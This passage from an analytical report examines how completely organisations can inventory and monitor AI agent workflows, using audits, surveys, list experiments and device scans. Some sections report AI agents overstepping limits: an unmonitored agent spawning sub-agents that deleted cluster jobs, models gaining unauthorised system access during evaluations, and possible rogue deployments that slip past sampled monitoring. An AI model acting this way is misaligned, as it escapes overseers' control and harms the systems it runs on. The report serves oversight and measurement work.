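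A similar problem arises with private employers under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires those that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to publish an independent bias audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, one with no published audit may be breaking the law, using a tool it considers exempt, or not using one at all. The share of covered employers that had published an audit could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100%, if only those 18 did. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, because finding no disclosure does not establish a violation.

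*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller's office, 2025) reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The difference must come from how the reviewers searched and what they counted. A low number of violations, like a low number of unlisted workflows, may only mean that the search was not thorough.

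### Monitoring coverage at AI developers

AI developers publish a different coverage figure, the share of their agents' activity that they monitor. These figures measure activity rather than workflows, and monitoring is only one of the three requirements for a governed workflow.

OpenAI said in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. Most of the unmonitored traffic, which was less than 0.1% of the total, came from custom or local setups, and OpenAI said it was working to close the gap.

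The denominator is internal coding traffic, so it leaves out customers' use, any internal agents that do other work, and probably other companies' agents that employees run without approval. Within those limits, the figure is likely to be more reliable than one based on an ordinary inventory, because OpenAI runs the models and can presumably count requests even when it does not monitor them. Most firms cannot count the requests made by a script on an employee's laptop.

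But monitoring can cover a high share of traffic and a much lower share of workflows. In the example firm's department, it covered 99% of traffic and 40% of workflows. A custom setup probably carries less traffic than a standard company tool, so more than 0.1% of OpenAI's coding workflows may well be unmonitored.

Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes an outside review of OpenAI's monitoring that summer. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, each placed a researcher at OpenAI for three weeks. The researchers could read internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.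 OpenAI was expanding the system at the time, and METR wrote that the exercise did not establish "the expanded system's current coverage".

The 99.9% figure applied to an earlier date and only to coding, so this does not refute it. A vulnerability also differs from a gap in coverage, since a monitor can receive every session and still fail to detect misbehaviour in some of them. A firm that counts a workflow as governed only if it has working monitoring would need evidence of both coverage and detection.

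### Gaps that Anthropic disclosed

In August, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its *Risk Report* (2026), which includes a section on unmonitored agents that had access to sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the report's security content, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log that employee's AI use or cover it with its automated offline monitoring. The agent then started its own sub-agents.

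The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that the sub-agents were unmonitored too. People noticed them and shut them down because they had deleted other jobs on the cluster, apparently by accident. Without those deletions, the episode might not have come to light. Anthropic acknowledged that its offline monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees" or all use within such clusters. An inventory of approved tools might not have revealed this gap, because the same agent could be monitored for one employee and not for another.

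Test environments were another gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during an outside organisation's evaluation. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations, some in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating all occurred where the company sampled 0.2% of activity.

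A company could truthfully say that it monitors an activity when it reviews one transcript in 500. A random sample of that size is useful for finding common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. Out of a million transcripts, the company would review 2,000, and a fault that occurs in 1% of transcripts would appear in about 20 of those. If only three of the million transcripts contained incidents, the sample would have a 0.6% chance (1 − 0.998³) of including at least one of them. A coverage figure for monitoring should therefore give the sampling rate or count only the transcripts that a person or automated system reviewed.

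A third gap arose from how traffic was labeled. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these chats took place over eleven months. According to thezvi, they came from about 50,000 people working for vendors that supply human feedback, and an "internal use" flag exempted them from the filters. These filters block dangerous requests, so they are a different safeguard from agent monitoring. But the error resembles that of an inventory that wrongly marks a workflow as minor, because the records existed the whole time and were excluded by their classification.

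By August 31, Anthropic had extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of its employees' use of agents based on its most advanced models. That phrase doesn't specify a percentage or which uses this monitoring still excludes. OpenAI's figure is precise but covers only coding traffic, a narrower category, so readers can't tell from the two statements which company monitors more of its agents.

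### What companies let reviewers see

Reviewers of AI developers have less freedom than GAO, which can investigate an agency and publish even if the agency dislikes the result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly could have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. A rogue deployment would be an unlisted workflow that no employee had created, so asking employees about their own tools would not find it.

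The companies could not veto the report, but any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It deserves credit for publishing these terms, but they limit what a reader can infer. A company with poor monitoring would have had the most reason to withdraw, and because withdrawals were not announced, readers cannot tell whether any companies besides the four listed participants had initially taken part.

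METR's later review of Anthropic had a narrower basis. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of its August report and called their own work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because they relied on Anthropic's own report, they could not look for agents that the company itself had not found.

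### From cases to a rate

A review that finds unlisted workflows often reveals why they were unlisted, and any organisation can check whether it has the same problems. At the IRS, the reasons included contracts nobody had searched and a unit that was used to secrecy. At Anthropic, they included an employee whose use was not logged and a label that exempted a whole stream of traffic.

The number of missing workflows is much harder to infer, because

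number found = number missing × share of the missing that the search would find

and a reviewer who follows leads does not know that share. If GAO's methods would uncover 90% of missing uses, the seven from the Criminal Investigation unit would imply about eight in all. If they would uncover 5%, there would be about 140. The workflows found may also be unusual. Auditors pursue the ones that look important, and accidents expose the ones that cause damage, so neither group is a safe guide to how many of the remaining unlisted workflows are consequential or governed.

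Suppose an outside auditor reads a tenth of the example firm's supplier contracts and finds 25 unlisted consequential workflows, none of them governed. The firm now has at least 265 consequential workflows. If no other unlisted workflow is governed, coverage is at most 210/265, or 79%, even if all 30 silent owners turn out to have governed workflows. Multiplying the 25 by ten to estimate the number in all the contracts could greatly overstate it. If the auditor began with the suppliers most likely to use AI, the other nine-tenths may contain far fewer than 225.

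## What surveys of employees and managers can show

A survey that asks a random sample of people the same question can estimate a rate for their whole company or country, within a known margin of error. An auditor who follows leads cannot get such a rate from the number of cases found. Published surveys on shadow AI are less useful for estimating completeness, because they report percentages of employees or companies, which cannot be converted into a percentage of workflows, and because they rely on people to admit that they broke a rule.

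### What employees admit

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, including 32,352 who had jobs. It used online panels chosen to match each country's adults by age, gender and region. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG partly funded the study, but the University of Melbourne researchers ran it independently.

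Employees in the survey answered the question "At your work, how often have you…" for a list of behaviours. Of those who used AI, 44% had used it in ways that contravened their employer's policies or guidelines (13% rarely, 31% sometimes or more often), and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Because 27% of employees never used AI at work, the 44% of AI users amounts to about 32% of all employees (0.44 × 0.73). Canale and Soulis instead give the 44% as a share of all employees.

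Many of these people may not run an agent. Among employees who used AI, 73% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and only 18% used specialised tools, a category that includes workflow automation. Someone who broke the rules once by pasting a customer list into a chatbot counts towards the 44%, even if they have no agent workflow.

The answers also depend on what the rules are and whether employees know them. In the same survey, 41% said their employer had a policy guiding the use of generative AI, 6% said it had a ban, and 19% did not know. Where the employer had a ban, 67% admitted to policy-breaking use. Since any use of a generative tool breaks a ban, some of the rest probably did not want to admit it, though others may have used only other kinds of AI. Gillespie and colleagues warn that their results may understate misuse, even though the survey was anonymous.

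Estimates of how many workers use AI depend on how often someone must use it to be counted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a Gallup poll of more than 22,000 US workers in autumn 2025, in which about 12% used AI daily, roughly a quarter at least a few times a week, and nearly half at least a few times a year. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of US workers how they use generative AI in their jobs. Samples like these are a good basis for estimating how many people use AI, but the estimates include approved use.

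### What managers report

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) headlined its April 2026 press release about its agent survey with the claim that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown AI agents. This overstates the result, because the 82% had only discovered such agents at some point in the past year, and half of those enterprises had done so more than once. An agent is no longer unknown once the IT department discovers it, and the department may have since registered it or shut it down.

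In January 2026, 418 IT and security professionals answered the survey online. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, commissioned and paid for it and helped write the questionnaire, and the Cloud Security Alliance analysed the data. The two partners do not explain in the press release how they recruited respondents, so it is unclear which companies the 82% covers. They also describe the result differently. The Cloud Security Alliance counts agents that security or IT did not know about. Token's *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026) describes agents created without the knowledge of security, IT or governance teams. An agent that the governance office had approved without telling IT would fit the first description but not the second.

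Since 68% of the respondents rated their visibility as high and 82% had found an unknown agent, at least 50% must have done both (68 + 82 − 100 = 50). Other surveys find far less confidence. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports one by Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, in which only 23% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders claimed full visibility. Rubrik's researchers thought even this figure was probably too high. Much of the difference between the surveys may come from their wording, since the first figure is for "high" visibility and the second is for "full" visibility.

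The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports where the agents turned up, which may be more useful to a firm planning a search. The most common places were internal automation environments (51%) and language-model platforms (47%).

Managers also report less rule-breaking than employees do. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Of these, 31% said unapproved tools were in use, and 32% believed people were using AI in ways their compliance team would not approve of (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The article quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy, but does not name a sponsor.

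That 32% conflicts with the 44% of AI users who admitted breaking policy, because a manager should say yes if even one person breaks the rules. If each AI user has a 44% chance of doing so, independently of the others, a team with five of them has a 94% chance of including at least one rule-breaker (1 − 0.56⁵). Rule-breakers probably cluster in some teams, which would lower that number, but probably not to 32% across a large company. Many managers must have been unaware of the rule-breaking or unwilling to report it. This is an old pattern. Canale and Soulis quote a review of 107 studies of shadow IT, the broader category of unapproved technology, which concluded that chief information officers "vastly underestimated" its extent.

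Interviews can reveal more about what managers know. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian organisations that run communications, energy or water infrastructure for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026). Leaders at 26 of the organisations described shadow AI as common, and one leader put its use at "close to 80 or 90% of people". The remaining organisation reported none, which it attributed to blocking unapproved tools early. Leaders elsewhere warned that blocking can push use onto personal devices, so that organisation may have had shadow AI it could not see.

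None of the 27 reported a shadow agent. Chance cannot explain the difference from the Cloud Security Alliance's 82%. Tightly regulated operators may have fewer agents, and the interviewees may have had something more elaborate in mind than an automated script. They may also not have known about shadow agents that existed. One said that staff had been building their own document-search systems "and us not knowing about it" until they wanted to share them. The same leaders would not have learned of an agent whose owner never wanted to share it. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues recruited through professional networks and do not claim that their sample is statistically representative. Their study is weak evidence that there were no shadow agents, though it is good evidence that these leaders knew of none.

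### Shares of firms, people and workflows

Even a perfectly accurate 82% would tell us almost nothing about completeness. Consider three firms that each have 500 consequential workflows:

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflows in the inventory | 495 | 200 | 100 |
| Unknown agents found in the past year | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Counts towards the 82% | yes | yes | no |
| Completeness | 99% | 40% | 20% |

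Firms A and B give the same answer, although A's inventory lacks five workflows and B's lacks 300. Firm C has never looked for unknown agents, so it is counted in the 18% of firms that did not report any. If C starts to search, it will soon find some, and the reported share of firms with unknown agents will rise even though C's inventory has improved.

The share of employees who run unlisted workflows has a different problem, because it doesn't reflect how many each person runs. Suppose the example firm has 5,000 employees and 160 unlisted consequential workflows. If 160 employees run one each, 3.2% of staff have an unlisted workflow. If eight engineers run 20 each, only 0.16% do. Completeness is 60% in both cases.

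It helps to ask organisations how many agents they have. Strata Identity's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents starts with identity governance* (2026) presents a survey of more than 285 IT and security professionals, run by the Cloud Security Alliance and commissioned by Strata, which sells identity software. The Alliance reported that 58% of organisations estimated they had between 1 and 100 agents. That range is too wide to serve as a denominator, and respondents could count only the agents they knew about. The Alliance itself thought the numbers showed confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent.

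### Why rule-breakers are hard to survey

People who break a policy have reason to ignore a survey about it, or to lie if they answer. Suppose the example firm surveys 1,500 randomly chosen employees, and 300 of them (20%) have set up an AI agent for work without registering it. Half of the 300 reply, as do 850 of the other 1,200. The firm now has 1,000 replies, a response rate of 67%, and 150 of them (15%) come from people with an unregistered agent. If only 60 of those people admit it, the firm will report 6% instead of the true 20%. Non-response accounts for five points of that 14-point error, and false answers account for the other nine.

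Some evidence suggests that people hide their use of AI. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 study of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, both of which sell AI products, in which 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, tried to detect false answers by asking 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own use and other students' use. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but they put the figure for their peers at 90%. The researchers concluded from the students' explanations that wanting to look good was a key cause of this gap. They also note that surveys of AI adoption in the same setting disagree by up to 40 percentage points.

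The gap does not measure how many students lied. The Hechinger Report points out that students may overestimate how many others use AI because they see it open on so many laptops. It also describes the 90% as the share of students who believed that the average student uses AI. If that was the question, the two figures could differ without anyone lying or misjudging, because when 60% of students use AI, every student could correctly say that the average student does.

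The same caution applies to Gillespie and colleagues' finding that 63% of employees had seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately, while 47% admitted doing so themselves. If one person in a team of ten uses AI inappropriately, the other nine may all say they have seen or heard of it.

Employees may also exaggerate their AI use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that workers might do this when employers want them to use AI, and Imas agreed that the context matters. A firm that promotes AI could therefore overestimate the use of its approved tools and still underestimate the use of unregistered agents.

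### List experiments

A list experiment lets people report something sensitive without revealing it individually. The example firm would split its 1,000 respondents at random into two groups of 500. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week" and "I manage other people". Each person reports only how many of the four are true. The second group sees the same four and a fifth, "I have set up an AI agent for work without registering it." Then

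share with an unregistered agent = average count in the second group − average count in the first

If the averages are 1.95 and 1.80, the estimate is the difference, 0.15, or 15%. Nobody can tell which employees have the agents, because an answer of 2 could refer to any two statements.

The method assumes that people count truthfully and that the extra statement does not change their answers to the others, according to *Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies it to language models. Someone for whom all five statements are true has to answer 5, which reveals that the extra statement is true of them, so the firm should pick harmless statements that rarely all apply to one person. If a third of the people with unregistered agents still leave them out of their count, the estimate falls from 15% to 10%. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) finds that the size of the bias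 depends on how likely people are to misreport and on the number of harmless questions, among other things.

The price is precision, because the harmless statements add random variation. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.124

or 12 points, so the 15% could be anything from 3% to 27%. If the firm asked the same 1,000 people directly and all of them told the truth, the margin would be 2.2 points. To match that, the list experiment would need about 31,000 respondents, and the firm has only 5,000 employees.

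*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) describes how to recover some precision. Researchers also ask everyone directly, accept each admission as true, and use the list experiment only to estimate how many of the rest gave a false denial. In the firm's case, 6% admit to an unregistered agent. If the list experiment gives 9.6% among the other 94%, the total is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.096, or 15%. The margin of error barely shrinks because so few people admitted to having one. If 44% had, it would shrink by about a quarter.

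Direct evidence from list experiments about hidden AI use comes mainly from universities. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) studied 1,386 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. They randomly assigned students to a control group, which saw four harmless statements, or to one of two groups that saw an extra statement about past or future cheating with ChatGPT. They then asked only the control group directly, since the others had already seen a statement about cheating. In the control group, 9.6% admitted to having cheated, but the list experiment put the share at 23.7%. Newton, in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, used a modified list experiment and estimated that 22% of the UK students surveyed had cheated in 2023/24.

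The Vietnamese study does not justify multiplying a firm's own survey result by 2.5. If the students' counts varied as much as those in the firm's example, the 23.7% estimate had a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The students also faced possible expulsion for repeated cheating, whereas an employee with an unregistered agent may face only some paperwork.

### Randomised response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed another method, randomised response, in 1965. Each employee flips two coins in private. Unless both land heads, the employee answers yes or no to "I have set up an AI agent for work without registering it." If both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, the employee answers yes or no to the opposite statement, "I have not." The firm sees the answer but not the coins, so a yes doesn't prove anything about the person who gave it.

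The firm can still estimate the total. If π is the share of people with an unregistered agent, the share who answer yes is

λ = 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π)

and therefore π = (λ − 0.25)/0.5. If 325 of the 1,000 respondents answer yes, π is (0.325 − 0.25)/0.5, or 15%. The margin is 5.8 points, so randomised response would need about 7,000 respondents to match a truthful direct question. This is much better than the list experiment, but still more people than the firm employs. Greater privacy costs more. If employees answered the opposite statement 40% of the time, the margin would be 15 points.

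Employees who distrust the survey can make the estimate too low. If one in ten respondents answers no regardless of the coins, λ falls to 0.2925 and the estimate drops from 15% to 8.5%. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that methods meant to reduce false answers sometimes fail because they confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. Asking employees to flip coins before answering questions about AI agents might well make them wonder what the firm plans to do to the agents' owners.

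For one firm, a direct question with an amnesty is probably the better choice, because an employer can promise not to punish anyone who registers an agent by a certain date, while a national pollster asking about cheating or drug use cannot remove the penalty. None of these methods reaches people who ignore the survey. In the example, even a perfect list experiment or randomised response would recover the 15% among those who replied, not the true 20%.

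### What a count of workflows would require

To count workflows, a survey has to ask about them one at a time. It could ask each employee to list every recurring task in which an AI tool carries out actions, and to say which systems the tool can change and what would happen if it failed. The governance team could then apply the firm's written criterion for consequential workflows and check each one against the inventory. This takes longer than a yes-or-no question about "using AI". Because employees have to identify their work, the survey can be confidential but not anonymous.

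The sample needs to come from a list of everyone who could run a workflow. A payroll list would leave out contractors, who may be among the least likely to register their tools.

Shared workflows need care, because one with several users has several chances of appearing in the sample. Suppose that the firm questions a random tenth of its employees, and they report unlisted consequential workflows 20 times. Twelve of the reports concern workflows with one user, and eight concern workflows with two. Multiplying all 20 reports by ten would give 200. The correct method divides each report by the number of people who could have made it:

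12 × 10 + 8 × 10/2 = 160

If no employee reports more than one workflow, the margin of error is about 70 either way, so the estimate would be roughly 90 to 230 unlisted workflows. A few engineers with dozens of agents each would widen that range a lot. The firm could limit this by surveying a larger share of its engineers and weighting each of their answers less.

This calculation assumes that people report everything they run. If they disclose only half of their unlisted workflows, the estimate falls from 160 to about 80, and the firm would put its completeness at 75% (240/320) when it is really 60%. Even if everyone answered honestly, a survey would miss some workflows, such as a scheduled agent that a former employee left running or one that another agent created. Current employees may not know that these workflows exist, although the workflows may leave traces on the firm's computers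 and networks.

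## What automated scans find and miss

An agent leaves different traces depending on where it runs and for how long. A firm can look for these traces on its devices and in its network logs, account permissions and purchasing records. Each source can reveal some agents that the others miss.

### Where agents leave traces

Device scans list installed software, running programs and the services those programs contact. They work best on commercial products. On the workstation that Canale and Soulis examined, the coding agent Claude Code left six kinds of evidence, including installation files, settings and a usage history. A short home-made agent left only two, a connection to a model provider and a command shell, both of which exist only while the script runs. Device scans can also overcount tools. The same workstation still had folders from three AI tools that were no longer installed.

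Network logs show which AI services the firm's computers contact, even briefly. They usually don't show which program made the connection, so an approved assistant and an unregistered script look alike if they use the same provider. Identifying the services also depends on the catalogue used to interpret the logs. Canale and Soulis note that Microsoft's network discovery product has a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications but cannot discover any outside it. A model that runs on a laptop may not contact any outside service, in which case these logs would not show it.

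Account records show which applications employees have allowed to read their work email or change shared files. Lagonsin (2026), in *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds*, an article on a security vendor's report, points out that such permissions can bring in software without the usual purchasing checks. These records can reveal an agent that runs entirely on another company's servers. But an agent built into approved software may inherit that software's permissions, so no new entry appears. Discovery products for accounts have gaps too. When Okta, which sells identity software, announced its product, it said the product did not yet cover managed AI platforms.

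Purchasing records show paid tools and model providers' bills, but not free tools, which produce no invoices. Canale and Soulis cite Gillespie and colleagues' finding that employees who used AI for work relied more on free public tools (70%) than on employer-provided ones (42%).

| | Hosted in the cloud | Short-lived | Model on the device | Personal device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device scan | no | often missed | sometimes | no |
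| Network log | only if traffic crosses the firm's network | yes, if the service is known | no | rarely |
| Account records | if it has its own permission | if it has its own permission | if it has its own permission | if it has its own permission |
| Purchasing records | if paid for | if paid for | rarely | rarely |

### A controlled test of a device scanner

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source scanner for Windows, and tested it on one workstation in November 2026. They ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that were not agents by themselves, and 9 harmless programs. They repeated the test five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights. The agents contacted real services with invalid keys, so no model answered them, and most sent harmless commands to a shell.

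Three of the harmless programs were "behavioural twins". Each ran the same script as one of the agents but contacted a service that had nothing to do with AI, such as an index of software packages. The researchers compared Agent Detector with a list of known product names and with two rules based only on behaviour. The narrower rule flags a script interpreter, such as Python, that has a secure web connection and has started a shell. The broader one flags any program that does both. With ordinary user rights, the results were:

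| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known product names | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behaviour rule | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behaviour rule | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. The rules could not exclude the twins without also missing the matching agents, because each twin behaves identically to its agent. Agent Detector could tell them apart because it also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider.

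Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the scanner's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. In the table, an agent counts as found if the scanner detected it in at least three of the five runs, and two of the 12 agents were detected in only three. Earlier versions wrongly flagged one harmless program and missed four agents. The researchers fixed both faults after seeing those results, so these cases no longer test the scanner on anything new. Every scan also took place within about half a minute of the agent starting. In three extra trials, the scanner missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine and one whose model service it could not identify.

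The sample is also tiny. Finding 12 agents out of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%, and flagging none of nine harmless programs is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 34%. Even those limits assume the test programs are a random sample of what firms run, which they are not. The uncertainty about false alarms matters most in a large firm. A test with nine harmless programs cannot distinguish a 2% false-alarm rate from zero, but in a firm with 100 agents and 5,000 harmless programs, a 2% rate would produce 100 false alerts, as many as the true ones from a scanner that found every agent.

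### What repeated scans add

Most of the synthetic agents stayed active throughout the test, which made them easy to find. One intermittent agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Canale and Soulis scanned for this agent 40 times at random intervals and detected it 15 times (38%, 95% confidence interval 23% to 54%).

If each scan has an independent chance p of finding an agent, the chance that at least one of k scans finds it is

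1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table uses p = 1/3. Its last column assumes that a third of the firm's agents are of a kind the scanner cannot detect.

| Scans | Share found if all are detectable | Share found if a third are not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 22% |
| 3 | 70% | 47% |
| 5 | 87% | 58% |
| 10 | 98% | 66% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 67% |

Five scans do much better than one, but no number of scans raises the last column above 67%. Given the confidence interval for p, the result for five scans could be anywhere from 73% to 98%.

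A firm can also calculate how many scans it needs to reach a chosen level of confidence. *Detectability and impact of repetitive surveys on threatened West African crocodylians* uses the formula log(1 − confidence) ÷ log(1 − p) to find how many surveys are needed to infer that a site has no crocodiles, where p is the chance that one survey detects crocodiles that are present. If a scan has a one-in-three chance of detecting an agent on a laptop, the firm needs eight clean scans to be 95% confident that the agent is absent. Those scans would not rule out agents that the scanner cannot detect.

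These calculations fail if the scans are not independent. In the main test, the scans and the intermittent agent's calls each came at nearly the same moments in every run. The scanner found that agent in three of the five runs with ordinary rights and in none of the five with administrator rights. Canale and Soulis traced the difference to timing, because a delay of up to a second was enough for a scan to miss the connection. A firm that scans at nine every morning could miss a short midnight job for years. Scanning at random times would give the firm some chance of finding it.

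The one-in-three chance also applies only while the agent is working. If it works for two hours a day, a scan at a random time has a 1/3 × 2/24, or 2.8%, chance of finding it, and five scans have a 13% chance. Even a constantly active agent can be missed, because for some providers Agent Detector relies on a temporary Windows record of recent address look-ups. Canale and Soulis kept 12 agents connected to such providers for six minutes, and no scan could identify a connection after 295 seconds, so an hourly scan would usually miss a connection that had been open all morning.

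### Estimating the chance of detection

A firm will rarely know p in advance, but it can estimate p from the scans. Ecologists make similar estimates with occupancy models, which they developed for animals that observers often overlook. *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) estimated that American toads occupied 49% of 32 wetland sites in Maryland, although observers had recorded them at only about 34%.

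The method depends on sites with mixed results. If observers find a toad on one visit but not on the next, and the toads have not left, the second visit was a miss. The proportion of misses at these sites helps estimate how many occupied sites observers missed on every visit.

Suppose that the example firm scans all its laptops twice. It finds an agent on 20 laptops both times and on 80 laptops once. Writing n₂ and n₁ for those two counts,

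p = 2n₂ ÷ (2n₂ + n₁) = 40/120 = 1/3

Two scans would then find 1 − (2/3)², or 5/9, of the laptops that have an agent. The firm found 100, so it would estimate a total of 100 ÷ (5/9), or 180, including 80 that both scans missed.

Suppose that another 90 laptops have only agents that the scanner cannot detect. Both scans of these laptops come back clean, as they would for laptops without agents. The counts are still 20 and 80 and the estimate is still 180, but the true number is 270. More scans would make the estimate of 180 more precise without moving it closer to 270. The firm would need a different kind of evidence, such as an inventory to compare with the scan results.

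The estimate can be wrong even for agents that the scanner can detect. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys*, a study of automated bird recorders, notes that the basic model assumes no false detections. If 20 laptops without agents each triggered one false alarm, the firm would have 100 single detections instead of 80, and its estimate would rise from 180 to 245. The basic model also assumes that all agents are equally easy to find. If half of the 180 laptops had a 60% chance of detection per scan and the other half had a 10% chance, the firm would estimate only about 120.

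For the estimate to be reliable, the same agents must also be running during each scan. *Applied Raptor Ecology* warns that if birds leave a nest partway through a season, later surveys miss them, so detection looks harder than it is and the model overestimates how many sites had birds. A firm should therefore finish its scans within a few days, before many agents start or stop.

### Turning alerts into a count of workflows

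An estimated 180 laptops with agents could run more or fewer than 180 workflows. Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector to report one finding for each combination of tool and user. Six clerks who use the same agent to match invoices would produce six findings for one workflow. An engineer who runs four workflows with one tool would produce only one finding. Someone has to find out what each agent does before merging or splitting the findings.

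Suppose the example firm's scans produce 330 alerts. Merging duplicates leaves 240 candidate workflows, 40 of which are already in the inventory. Analysts review 120 of the other 200 and find that 30, or 25%, are consequential workflows. The remaining 80 await review. The firm would be treating all 80 as harmless if it left them out of the count, or as consequential if it included them all.

Survey researchers face this choice when they cannot tell whether an unanswered address or phone number belongs to someone eligible for the survey. Amaya, Marlar and English (2025), in *Estimating the Eligibility Status of Cases with Unknown Eligibility*, describe the simplest solution, which applies the eligible share among resolved cases to the unresolved ones:

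e = eligible ÷ (eligible + ineligible) = 30/120 = 0.25

The 80 unreviewed candidates would then add about 20 consequential workflows, for a total of about 50 unlisted ones. Even if the reviewed candidates were a random sample, the estimate of 20 would have a margin of error of about 10. If the firm has 160 unlisted consequential workflows, the other 110 never triggered an alert, so this calculation cannot count them.

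The observed rate can be too high or too low for the unresolved cases. Amaya and colleagues point out that the US postal service returns most mail sent to unoccupied homes, so addresses that produce no reply at all are likely to be occupied, and the observed rate is too low for them. *How can we estimate "e"?* (2009) explains that the observed rate is too high in telephone surveys, because many numbers that nobody ever answers do not belong to a household. Similarly, the firm's 25% is too high for the remaining alerts if analysts began with the most alarming ones, and too low if they first cleared the obvious false alarms.

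The rate may also differ between types of record, and Amaya and colleagues recommend estimating it separately for each list a survey samples from. Suppose that 24 of 80 reviewed device alerts were consequential workflows (30%), but only 6 of 40 reviewed account alerts were (15%). If the unreviewed alerts consist of 10 from devices and 70 from accounts, they add 10 × 0.30 + 70 × 0.15, or about 14 workflows, instead of the 20 given by the combined rate of 25%.

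The Census Bureau's *Appendix D3-A*, its standard for household surveys, forbids using an estimated rate unless the survey states a "defensible basis" for it. That is a good rule for AI coverage too, because a manager can improve the reported figure by assuming that few unreviewed alerts matter. The firm could get a defensible rate by reviewing a random 20 of the 80 unreviewed alerts. If two of those turned out to be consequential workflows, it would estimate eight among the 80.

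### Two vendor figures

Companies that sell scanning software also publish figures from their customers' systems. Reco's *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap* (2026) states that four in five AI tools operate with no IT oversight. According to Lagonsin, the data came from 62 large enterprises, where only 20% of AI tools had approval from IT or security staff. Approval does not show whether a tool is governed as defined here, since an approved tool may have no monitoring and an unapproved one may have plenty.

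The denominator is also a count of tools. It includes browser extensions and connectors that link agents to data or other software, according to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*. If a firm has ten AI tools and the only two approved ones run 90 of its 100 agent workflows, 80% of its tools lack approval but only 10% of its workflows depend on the unapproved ones. The eight unapproved tools could just as easily run 90 of the workflows, and the share of tools lacking approval would still be 80%.

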